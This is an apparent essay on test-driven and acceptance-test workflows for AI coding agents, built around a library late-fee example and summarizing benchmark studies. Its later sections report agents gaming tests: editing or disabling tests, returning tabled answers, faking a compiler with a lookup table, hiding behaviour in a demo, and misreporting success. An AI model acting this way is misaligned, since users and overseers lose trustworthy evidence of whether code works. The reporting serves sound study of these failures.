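*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a larger job: writing a complete test suite for each of 165 command-line programs from a specification, typically about 5,600 words long, without seeing the program. For each program, the researchers made an average of 74 faulty versions, each violating one requirement. In a separate task, the same agents built the programs from the same specifications.

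| Model | Planted faults its tests caught | Share of its tests that a correct program passes | Reference tests its own programs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

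Working from the specifications, the two best models built programs that passed more than 90% of the reference tests, but the tests they wrote caught only about half the faults. When GPT-5.6 Sol could try out a correct program while writing its tests, its score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so unclear specifications don't explain the gap.

The agents mostly tested the main function and left out combinations. In one specification, a search command accepts several files, but a faulty version ignored the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol missed the fault because its test used only one file. A test suite for the library could miss a similar fault if no test has a reader return two books at once.

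Sol's score rose from 31.3% at its lowest reasoning setting to 46.5% at its highest. Its test suites were about a fifth the size of the reference suites. The researchers derived the specifications from the reference tests, and ordinary projects have worse ones. When the researchers replaced the specifications of 30 programs with the projects' own documentation, Sol's score on those programs fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

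### When the test and the code share a mistake

A weak test misses faults at random points, but a test can also contain the same mistake as the program. Suppose an agent takes the library's free days to mean that the first 2 days are never charged. It writes a scenario in which the fine for a book 3 days late is 0.20, then a function that charges only from the third day. The scenario passes, although the librarian wants 0.60 for all 3 days.

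The agent's two errors are correlated, which means that one makes the other more likely. The chance that a misreading gets past the test is

> P(undetected) = P(code misreads the rule) × P(test misreads it the same way, given that the code did)

If a programmer and an independent tester each have a 10% chance of misreading the rule in this way, both will misread it 1% of the time. If one agent writes the test and the code from the same understanding, the test will almost always repeat the code's misreading, and the error gets through nearly 10% of the time.

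Tests from a second model add limited protection against faults that the first model's tests miss. Egashira and colleagues combined the test suites of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the suites' misses had been independent, the combination would have left roughly 18% of the faults uncaught, but it left 41%. The other two models' suites caught only 550 of the 5,546 faults that Opus's suite missed. This overlap limits the benefit of adding a second model, whatever the cause. It doesn't prove that the models misread the specifications in the same way, because some faults are harder to expose than others.

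Tests that an agent writes while it works may do little to improve the result. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 attempts to fix 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the problems and created test files for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created test files for 97.6%.

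It is hard to judge the value of tests by comparing different models, so the researchers also changed the instructions. GPT-5.2 wrote tests for nearly every problem when asked to, and again solved 359, with 27 newly solved and 27 no longer solved. Gemini 3 Pro solved 5 fewer after a similar request. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 13 and 9 fewer, respectively, when told not to write tests. None of the differences was statistically significant, although the data for Kimi are also compatible with a real loss of about 6 percentage points.

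The contents of the test files may help explain this. In the problems it solved with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that printed a value and only 5 that checked one. The agent then judged the printed values itself, a practice that early XP advice warned customers against. These results don't show that scenarios agreed with a customer are useless to an agent, because the tests in this study contained only the agent's own assumptions.

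### Should the agent be allowed to revise its tests?

Beck forbids changing a test's expected result to match the program's output. But if the agent misunderstood the task when it wrote the test, keeping the test fixed pushes the agent to repeat the mistake in the code. *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore had an agent write tests first and then let it revise both the tests and the code after each run, for up to ten rounds.

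They tried this on 455 functions from eight Python projects and judged the results by the projects' own tests, which the agent never saw. GPT-5-mini completed 78.2% of the functions this way and 61.3% in a standard coding agent. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 90.8%, compared with 84.2%. Over the rounds, the agents' tests generally agreed more often with a correct program and caught more planted faults. Freezing the tests after the first round would have left more false expectations in them.

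The two agents also differed in their tools and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from revising the tests. Writing tests first had only a small effect by itself. On short programming problems, a prompt that asked for tests before code beat the best other prompt by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

An agent that is free to revise both the test and the code can also make them agree on the wrong answer, and the test will then pass. A sensible rule would be to let the agent revise the tests it drafted for itself, but not a scenario that the librarian has approved. If an approved scenario looks wrong, the agent can ask about it, as the team did with its red cards.

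### Does the conversation survive?

The agent can't work out from the code whether the fine for a book 3 days late should be 0.20 or 0.60, so somebody has to ask the librarian. TiCoder, which Sarah Fakhoury and colleagues presented in 2024, was an early attempt to have a model generate such questions. The model wrote several candidate programs and proposed tests that would tell them apart. The user said whether each expected result was right, and the system discarded the programs that were inconsistent with the answer.

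In a study of 15 programmers, those who used TiCoder were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly, and they reported less mental effort. The researchers also simulated a user who always knew the right answer, though real customers sometimes don't, as the library's red cards show. Within five questions to this simulated user, the share of problems that the models of the time solved on their first attempt rose by an average of 46 percentage points.

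A participant at the 2025 XP conference described a similar technique, in which the AI presents each acceptance test to business people as a multiple-choice question. For the library, it might ask whether a member who returns a book 3 days late owes 0.20, 0.60 or nothing. The librarian could answer in seconds but would have to make a decision, whereas it's easy to approve a finished scenario that says 0.20 without thinking it through.

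Both techniques depend on the user being asked the right question. If all of TiCoder's candidate programs handle the free days the same way, they will give the same result for the third day, and the user will never be asked about it. In the library's meeting, the tester thought of that question. Feng and colleagues' collection of real software requests suggests that such gaps in requests are common.

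Approving scenarios is also a weaker check than writing them. Rose says that reviewing scenarios gives people confidence that the team has understood what the stakeholders want. When an agent writes them, the stakeholders can still find errors, but correct scenarios no longer show that anyone on the team understands the rules. Similarly, a participant at the XP conference said that people used to take a document as a sign that its author had thought about the problem, but can't if a model wrote it. Others observed that programmers discover gaps in a specification while they write the code, so a team that hands the coding to an agent loses those discoveries too.

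A session on Example Mapping at the conference also advised, as Wynne does, leaving the Gherkin until after the meeting. An agent could then write the Gherkin from the cards, and people would still have the conversation. Rathnayake and colleagues' results fit this division of work, since the models needed detailed descriptions and somebody first had to find out the details.

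## Do agents build better software when acceptance tests come first?

Suppose the librarian has approved the four late-fee scenarios, and an agent receives them before it writes any code. The scenarios may include details the request left out, such as the fee for the third day. The agent can also run them and fix whatever fails, and starting from tests may lead it to work in smaller steps. An experiment that gives tests to only one of two groups of agents measures the combined effect of all three. In *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey of 87 research records, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) warn that a better result may come from the extra information in the tests and not from a test-first process.

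### What agents gain from reading the tests

Extra information helps even when the agent has no tests to run. When people in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment had to spell out invariants and edge cases, their programs failed about half as many hidden tests. Still, only one of the 24 programs built that way passed all 33 tests.

In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents write a whole software project from a description, normally without seeing the tests that determine their score. In one experiment, the agents could see the entire test suite, and scores rose substantially but stayed below 60%. Missing information was therefore only part of the problem. The agents also struggled to make many files work together. These results are from 2025 models, and stronger ones would probably score higher.

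*CodeSpec* (2026) gives an agent executable specifications of the software's behavior and architecture. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent passed 70.7% of the tests with both specifications, 64.0% with only the architectural one, and 62.6% with neither. The two lower figures have uncertainties of five to six points, nearly as large as the differences. The agent both reads the specifications and gets feedback from running them, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from each.

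### Four ways to build the same application

*From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) isolates the feedback better. It treats web applications as a hard case because nobody can tell from the code alone whether a button works. Its system, TDDev, starts the finished application and has a language model test it by using it in a browser.

Each acceptance test lists steps and an expected result. For the library, the step might be to return Maya's book 5 days late, and the expected result a fee of 1.00. The tester reads a text version of the page, takes an action and reads the page again, repeating this until it can report a pass, a fail or a partial pass. After a failure, TDDev sends the coding agent a report of what the tester did and saw. In one report, the tester filled in an email address and password but found no button to submit the form.

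The researchers drew 20 applications at random from a benchmark of 101 and had agents build each one under four conditions:

- No loop: the agent builds the application once and gets no tools for running the tests.
- Feature by feature: TDDev asks for one feature at a time and tests it before moving on.
- Whole project: the agent builds everything, then TDDev runs all the tests and reports all the failures, for up to five rounds.
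- Agent decides: the agent gets the testing tools and a description of the test-driven workflow, but chooses when to test and when to stop.

The feature-by-feature condition follows this algorithm:

```text
passed = empty list
for each test:
    the agent builds the feature
    repeat up to 5 times:
        start the application
        run this test and every test in passed
        if none of them fails:
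            add this test to passed
            go on to the next test
        the agent repairs the code, using the failure reports
```

The `passed` list is a regression suite that grows by one test per feature. TDDev moves on to the next feature after even a partial pass. If a feature still fails after five rounds, TDDev skips it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tested every finished application. The score is the percentage of tests passed, with a partial pass counting as half. Most of the runs used a simple coding agent, so that built-in planning features wouldn't affect the comparison. One set of runs used OpenCode, a full-featured open-source agent.

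| Coding agent and model | No loop | Feature by feature | Whole project | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| Simple agent, MiniMax-M3 | 65.1 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| OpenCode, MiniMax-M3 | 72.0 | 89.2 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| Simple agent, Qwen3.5 | 75.0 | 79.8 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| Simple agent, Qwen3.5, with Sonnet as tester | 75.0 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 84.4 |

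With Sonnet and MiniMax, every kind of loop raised the score by at least 15 points, and every gain was statistically significant. Sonnet was both the tester and the final judge in its own runs, which could have inflated its scores. But MiniMax gained about as much with a different tester in the loop, so this possible bias can't explain most of the improvement.

The choice of loop mattered less. The study tested each loop against no loop, but not against the other loops. For Sonnet, the 95% confidence interval is 77.5 to 90.8 for feature by feature and 76.1 to 90.2 for whole project, so the two are practically indistinguishable. Fucci and colleagues found a weak link between short, even steps and quality among professional programmers, but the TDDev comparison shows no clear benefit for strong models from working feature by feature. Sonnet did best when it managed the work itself. In that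 setting, it ran the tests an average of 7.3 times per application, while MiniMax ran them 11.8 times and scored lower.

Results from 20 applications are noisy. For example, Qwen3.5 had the highest score without a loop, even though an outside index of coding ability ranked it the weakest of the three models.

### When the tester is wrong

Liang, Wan and colleagues checked their tester on ten small applications, including a to-do list and a calculator. Each application had a working version and one with a planted defect, and the tester ran two tests on each version. It failed the defective versions all 20 times, but also failed the working ones 5 times out of 20. In one false alarm, a test step was to click the calculator's add button, and the tester searched for the word "Add" when the button was labeled "+".

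When Qwen3.5 was both developer and tester in the study, it often reported its own mistakes in operating the browser as application defects, and one such mistake used up all five rounds. The developer then tried to repair code that already worked, and ran out of attempts before reaching the real defects. The study calls such errors "conservative but safe" because they only trigger an unnecessary repair, but these results make that hard to accept.

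| With Qwen3.5 as developer | Qwen3.5 as tester | Sonnet as tester |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs that ended in a fail | 56.2% | 21.3% |
| Features that TDDev gave up on | 48.8% | 12.1% |
| Accepted features that later failed | 47.6% | 14.7% |

With only the tester replaced, Qwen3.5 scored higher in all three loops than it did with no loop, although only the gain under "agent decides" was statistically significant. Qwen3.5 could make the repairs once it got reliable reports.

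Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, got a similar result with a small model that fixes reported bugs. They trained a copy of the model to write tests that separate correct repairs from incorrect ones. When the trained copy checked the original model's repairs, the share of bugs fixed rose from 31.9% to 36.5%.

In a BDD team, the step definitions serve as the tester. If the step definition for "Then she owes 1.00" reads the wrong field on the page, the agent will keep changing a fee function that is already correct. A person would soon suspect the test, but the TDDev loop has no step for checking whether the test itself is wrong.

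### What the loop breaks and what it costs

Repairs can also break features that worked. In the whole-project runs with MiniMax and the simple agent, 14 of the 20 applications scored lower in at least one round than in the round before. Some of these repairs had changed navigation, filtering or data handling that several features shared. By the tester's own scoring, the average peaked at 73.4 in the third round and ended at 72.4. Sonnet's average rose in every round, from 61.2 to 81.7, although 7 of its applications dropped at least once. The study recommends keeping the best version rather than automatically keeping the last.

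Building feature by feature should make such damage easier to trace, because the agent finds out about it while still working on the change that caused it. But this takes many more calls to the model. With Sonnet, the feature-by-feature loop used 4.26 million more tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per application than no loop. The whole-project loop achieved nearly as large a gain with about a third of the extra tokens, 1.50 million. Letting the agent decide added 4.03 million. Input made up 96.3% of all tokens, since the model has to read its context again at each call.

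The loop does save people's attention. Three developers each built one application with an ordinary AI web builder and one with the same builder plus TDDev. The ordinary sessions averaged 15.2 minutes, including 4.7 minutes of typing corrections and other manual work. The TDDev sessions took 18.7 minutes and needed no help after the setup. During the setup, however, the developers had to revise the acceptance tests that TDDev proposed, and the reported figure of zero minutes of manual work excludes those revisions.

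### What TDDev did not vary

The feature-by-feature condition looks like ATDD, but TDDev showed the agent the overall goal and all the acceptance tests before asking for the first feature. In the library example, the agent would already know about the free days and the cap while writing the daily charge. The condition therefore tests building in small steps, but can't show what happens when tests arrive one slice at a time.

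The final score also came from the same human-written tests used in the loop. The no-loop agent had read these tests too, but it had only one attempt and wasn't shown the result. An agent with several attempts and a list of its failures will naturally pass more of the tests it is working on, and its score is little evidence about anything those tests leave out. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between an agent's results on tests it can see and on tests it can't.

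TDDev could have supported a stronger experiment, because it can draft acceptance tests from the request. If those drafts had guided development and the human-written tests had been used only for scoring, the result would have been better evidence of whether the applications did what people wanted. TDDev's drafts for the full benchmark covered 575 of the 647 human-written tests, and many of the misses involved details that the request didn't mention, such as a confirmation message or the order of a list.

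Part of the gain may come from working longer. The agents with a loop used at least a million more tokens per application than those without one, and no agent got the same extra budget without test results.

### Does the order matter?

Every TDDev agent had the tests before it wrote any code, so the study can't show whether getting them first is better than getting them later. There is little direct evidence on this for agents. In Yu and colleagues' study, prompting for tests before code improved results on short problems by less than two percentage points.

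Mohsin and colleagues had a small Qwen model attempt 500 reported bugs under eight sets of instructions, each describing a different way of working. One set told the agent to write tests first and proceed in small increments. The model fixed 305 bugs (61.0%) under at least one set of instructions, which is more than it fixed under any single set. The test-first agent therefore missed some bugs that the model fixed under other instructions. Eight ordinary attempts by the same model fixed only about 48% of the bugs, which suggests that varying the method helped more than repeating it, although the two runs had different budgets.

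The same paper has better evidence for seeing the test fail, one part of the test-first routine. An agent that writes its test after the repair never sees it fail, and the test may not exercise the bug. Mohsin and colleagues' search procedure therefore runs the agent's test twice, once on the repaired program and once with the repair removed. A test that passes both times earns no credit, and the procedure stops searching that part of the program. With this check and several others, the procedure fixed 52.8% of the bugs, compared with 47.4% when the second run was left out.

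Cucumber School's rule never to trust a test that you haven't seen fail therefore seems to apply to agents too. But a program can enforce the rule after the code is written, by undoing the repair and checking that the test fails. An agent can do this in seconds, which weakens one practical argument for writing the test first. The argument for agreeing on the expected result first still holds, because a test can fail without the right lines of code and pass with them while expecting the wrong result, such as 0.20 on the third day.

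### When requirements arrive in stages

TDDev's agents had the whole specification from the start, but a team that works in slices doesn't have a whole specification when it begins. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, agents completed more tasks when they received the requirements in stages than when they received the same requirements all at once.

One of their tasks extends Excalidraw, a drawing program, in six stages. The user first asks for a menu for adding connected shapes, then for the menu to create a shape joined to the original by an arrow, and then for the arrow to follow when someone drags either shape. Later stages let the user convert one shape into another without losing its text or connections, blur parts of the drawing, and clip content to a shape's outline. The agent keeps its code and the conversation throughout. After each stage, hidden checks test the new behavior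 and everything requested before it. To ensure that each stage adds something, the researchers required its checks to fail on the previous stage's reference solution and pass on the current one's.

In 130 of the 732 pairs of runs that could be compared, the staged run succeeded and the upfront run failed. The reverse happened in 47. Staging raised every model's success rate, by 5 to 20 percentage points. But the staged runs used an average of 12.1 million tokens, compared with 6.9 million for the upfront runs. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, used more than five times as many tokens with staging for a gain of 10 points. Giving all the requirements upfront used fewer tokens per completed task. Nobody tested whether using the extra tokens for a second attempt with the full specification would help.

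When the user also reported failures, the agent had up to two chances per stage to fix them. Agents handled new requests better than corrections. They got the new behavior right on the first response 77.3% of the time when a request brought information they couldn't have had earlier, but after a stage had failed its checks, they got everything working again in only 15.4% of cases. A fifth of the repairs that fixed a single requirement still left another stated requirement unmet.

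These agents had no acceptance tests and had to devise their own checks. In 75.3% of the runs that ended in failure, the agent had skipped the route a user would take or had checked something else instead. One agent confirmed that an internal function for merging data worked, but the live service was still using the old code. An acceptance test that goes through the real interface should catch that mistake, which is a reason to expect a loop like TDDev's to help, although no condition in this experiment included one.

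The models differed widely in how much existing behavior they preserved. GPT-6 Astra preserved all 57 requirements that had worked at one stage and that the researchers could recheck. Grok 4.6 lost 13 of 46. In one task, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage after a failure report, then introduced an error in the second stage that stopped the program from running. It kept adding features for four more stages without fixing the error.

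Staging may also cause a problem that doesn't show up in these averages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that settles an ambiguity in its own way and starts building before the user corrects it. Even after the correction, the plan and the half-finished code still follow the earlier reading. The paper suggests rewriting all the accepted decisions as one current specification and restarting from that, at the risk of repeating work or committing to a provisional design too early. A team with an up-to-date set of scenarios already has much of that specification. The experiment behind this account didn't involve coding agents with tools, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often the problem spoils a program.

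### Code that gets harder to change

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure whether the next change to a program will be harder to make, since hidden checks show only whether old behavior survives. It has 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of the previous conversation. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, with a few examples, and the agent can't see the test suite.

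In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first version handles only Python. Later versions add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that designs its first version around Python has to rework it twice.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). It passed all the tests for new behavior at 55 checkpoints, but failed at least one older test at 26 of those. Across all models, programs passed the tests of their core functions at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end. Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, a benchmark with 98 milestones, where pass rates fell from 80% to 38% when agents had to build on their own code. The models in *SlopCodeBench* date from late 2025 and the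 first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

The study measures the decline of the code itself in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few tangled functions. It starts by giving every function a mass:

> mass = *complexity* × √*lines*

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through the function. The library's `lateFee` has two paths and four lines, so its mass is 2 × √4 = 4. A function with 30 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 300. Erosion is the share of the total mass that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. A program with one 300-mass function and 25 functions like `lateFee` has an erosion of 300/400, or 0.75.

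Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints because the model kept adding near-identical branches for each new option. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end.

Code written by people also decays, but less. In 473 open-source Python projects, average erosion was 0.34, half the agents' 0.68, and erosion rose over time in 53% of the projects. Comparing levels of erosion is more informative than comparing how fast it rises, because the intervals differ. Every checkpoint adds a feature, but the researchers sampled commits (saved changes) at random from each project's history, so any amount of work may separate two sampled commits.

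Instructions to write cleaner code helped at the start, but with most models the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. When GPT-5.5 got a list of bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

These results don't show that working in stages causes the decay, because no agent in *SlopCodeBench* got all the requirements at once. The agents also lacked two things that a TDD programmer has: a regression suite to run after each change, and a separate step for tidying the code while those tests stay green. The list of bad habits encouraged tidy code but gave the agent no safe way to check that tidying hadn't changed the code's behavior. Whether adding both would slow the decay is still unknown, and the question is pressing for teams that plan to have agents build software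 slice by slice.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have compared giving agents all the acceptance tests at the start with giving them the same tests one slice at a time. Existing studies address the question indirectly, in different ways.

| Study | When the agent learned the requirements | Acceptance tests it could run |
|---|---|---|
| TDDev | All at the start | All from the start, except without a loop |
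| Feng and colleagues | All at the start or in stages | None |
| *SlopCodeBench* | In stages | None |

The result is hard to predict. An agent that could see the tests for all the languages in the code-search problem might design for them from the start, but one that saw only the Python tests would have fewer requirements to handle at once. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that having fewer requirements could matter more. A fair experiment would have to give both groups the same number of tokens and score them on tests neither had seen.

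Even that would measure only part of what a team gains by writing scenarios late, because the experimenter would be holding back tests that already exist. In the library example, a complete set written on the first day could have contained the wrong fee for a book 3 days late.

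## What goes wrong when the agent aims at the scenarios?

Suppose the library's four late-fee scenarios are correct and an agent reports that all four pass. The program may still charge the wrong fee for a book 10 days late, because many wrong functions fit four examples. The risk depends partly on what the agent could see and change while it worked.

### Four levels of access

| What the agent can do with the tests | A shortcut this allows in the library's program |
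|---|---|
| Edit them | Empty the step definition for "Then she owes 1.00", so that it checks nothing |
| Read and run them, but not edit them | Return the four agreed fees from a table |
| Run them and see only their names and verdicts | Show the right fee on the one screen the tests use, and leave the fee function unfinished |
| Neither read nor run them | None that targets the tests, but the agent gets no warning of its mistakes either |

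An ordinary coding agent can change any file in the project, so it can edit the tests unless somebody prevents it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and its classifier labeled 45 of them as test tampering. Nobody verified the complaints, so they can't show how often this happens. *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

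Hiding the source of the tests helps less than one might expect, because the agent can still learn from which tests pass or fail. If it sees that a test named "Book is 40 days late" has failed, it can change the fee for 40 days and run the test again. With 26 possible fees between 0.00 and 5.00, it would find the right one within 26 attempts without learning that the library caps late fees.

### Tests that contradict the request

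*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents existing programming tasks whose tests a model had altered to contradict the written description, so no program that followed the description could pass. In one task, the agent must write a function that counts the numbers in a range that meet certain conditions. For the range 10 to 20 the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A second version of each task keeps the original check alongside the altered one, so the tests also contradict each other.

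The agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had taken a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible bug-fixing tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short, self-contained problems with one altered value, it passed only 2.9%. The models are from 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the experiment is still the clearest test of how access and instructions affect cheating.

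The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. When a test required one value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once wrote a function that counted its own calls so it could return a different answer the second time.

Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still write code that recognized a particular test. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also completed fewer of the ordinary, solvable tasks because they had lost useful feedback.

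Prompt wording made a large difference on the short problems. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when instructed only to implement the description and not to modify the tests. Adding an instruction to look for flawed tests and stop if they found any cut the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the bug-fixing tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

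One reason may be that the agents had no way to stop, because the system sent each failed attempt back and asked for another. The researchers also tried letting agents end the task by flagging it for a person, much as a team uses a red card in Example Mapping. With that option, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory bug-fixing tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

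A BDD team might object that an agent should trust the tests, since a scenario the librarian approves is probably right if it contradicts an older sentence in the request. The agents in this experiment had instructions to do the opposite, so following the test meant disobeying those instructions. An agent could still misread the situation in good faith, although that is a less plausible explanation for the object that equals any text. One task was to make a web framework stop using two outdated option names, but the altered test expected an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and described it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse.

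### When every visible test passes

Zhao and colleagues' SpecBench has 30 tasks, each to build a complete program from a written specification, and its tests don't contradict anything. (Hamblin and colleagues published a different benchmark with the same name in 2026.) In Zhao and colleagues' own versions, the smallest program, a parser for the JSON data format, takes about 1,500 lines, and the largest, an operating system kernel, takes about 110,000.

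The agent gets the specification and a set of visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. The held-out tests check the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test joins the tables, groups the result and filters the groups. The specification warns that people will use the features together, and the researchers' version passes both sets. They then calculate:

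> gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The agents in the study, including Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores was larger for larger programs. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, and found that it grows by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

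The fit is weak, with an R² of 0.21 where 1 would be perfect, so the line can't reliably predict the gap for a particular project. Some small programs had features that interacted in difficult ways, and some large ones split into independent parts. But the trend makes sense, since larger programs have many more combinations of features. Working in slices wouldn't obviously help, because the finished program would be just as large.

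The most blatant case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into something a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table. It then wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers there, the same trick as the library's table of agreed fees. This "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

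Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. But a separate search procedure kept the version with the highest score on the visible tests.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked alone but not together. In one database, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. The database passed all the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones.

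### Does the gap measure gaming or inability?

Zhao and colleagues overstate their case by calling the whole gap reward hacking. Combining three database features is harder than getting each one to work, so a programmer who was honestly trying but not very good would also show a gap. Weaker models did have larger gaps than stronger ones in the study, though their visible scores were almost the same.

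*ImpossibleBench*, where models can pass only by cheating, found a different pattern. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more often on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and tasks. Still, if SpecBench's gap mostly measured willingness to cheat, we would expect the trends to match better.

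Zhao and colleagues tested part of the objection by adding combinations of features to the visible tests. If agents can make features work together and lacked only the feedback to do so, the gap should shrink. On a database task it fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler it rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed, which suggests that the agents found those combinations too difficult. Missing feedback and inability both seem to contribute to the gap, in proportions that vary by task.

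An earlier experiment by the same group is harder to explain by inability alone. Agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible score measured each piece in isolation, but the real goal was to speed up the larger program that used it. The gap between success on the visible score and success on the real goal grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. It grew because the models kept finding improvements to the visible score that didn't help the larger program, not because they became less able during a run.

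Sometimes neither explanation fits, and the agent misses a requirement because no test covers it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 built a C compiler of 186,000 lines under continuous human supervision, using a well-known suite of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. It handled combinations of features well, but it accepted programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. Nothing in the compiler was faked, and rejecting such programs is surely easier than what it already did. But all the programs in the suite it was built with were valid, so nobody had tested whether it rejected invalid ones. The library's program would have the same flaw if no scenario involved returning a book that nobody had borrowed.

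The gap is a reasonable measure of how far passing tests overstate a program's quality, but it is weak evidence of the agent's motive. A program that fails every test also has a gap of zero. A team would need to look at both scores, and at the code, before deciding what had gone wrong.

### A perfect score without the library

The held-out tests in SpecBench eventually reveal the problem. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes a failure that even a complete set of behavioral tests can miss, because it concerns what the agent delivered rather than how the software behaves.

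The task was to rebuild a Microsoft web table that lets users select rows, sort, resize columns and navigate with the keyboard. The original uses the React framework, and the agents had to produce an equivalent library for another framework, Angular, so that other programmers could reuse the table's parts. The agents could read the original's source code, which left little doubt about how the table should behave. The written instructions explicitly required reusable parts rather than a single demo.

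Two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and one with GPT-5.5, each made three attempts under three conditions. In the first, they had no access to the 222 tests. In the second, they could run the tests but see only their names and verdicts, and the instructions called the tests "a development aid, not … the goal". The third removed that warning and some of the other guidance.

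A library of page components does nothing until a page uses it, so the tests ran on a demo page that the agent had built. If an agent hadn't built one, the researchers wrote one afterwards. They then checked whether the demo really used the library for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation.

| Agent and condition | Tests passed in each run, out of 222 | Runs in which some of the library was unused or missing |
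|---|---|---|
| Claude, no tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude, tests with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude, tests without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT, no tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT, tests with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT, tests without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Of the 12 runs with access to the tests, 11 scored 221 or 222. But in 7 of the 12, the agent had written some or all of the four behaviors directly into the demo, and the library's version was either unused or didn't exist. One GPT run put everything in a single 1,758-line file and produced no library.

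Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries and running the tests again. When they disabled the resizing code in one GPT library, all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they made the same change to a Claude library that its demo did use, 12 of the 29 failed. They disabled all 12 unused parts they had found, and the test results never changed.

In the run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them. It built a real library, much like the agents without tests did. So access to the tests didn't cause the problem by itself, although this is a single run.

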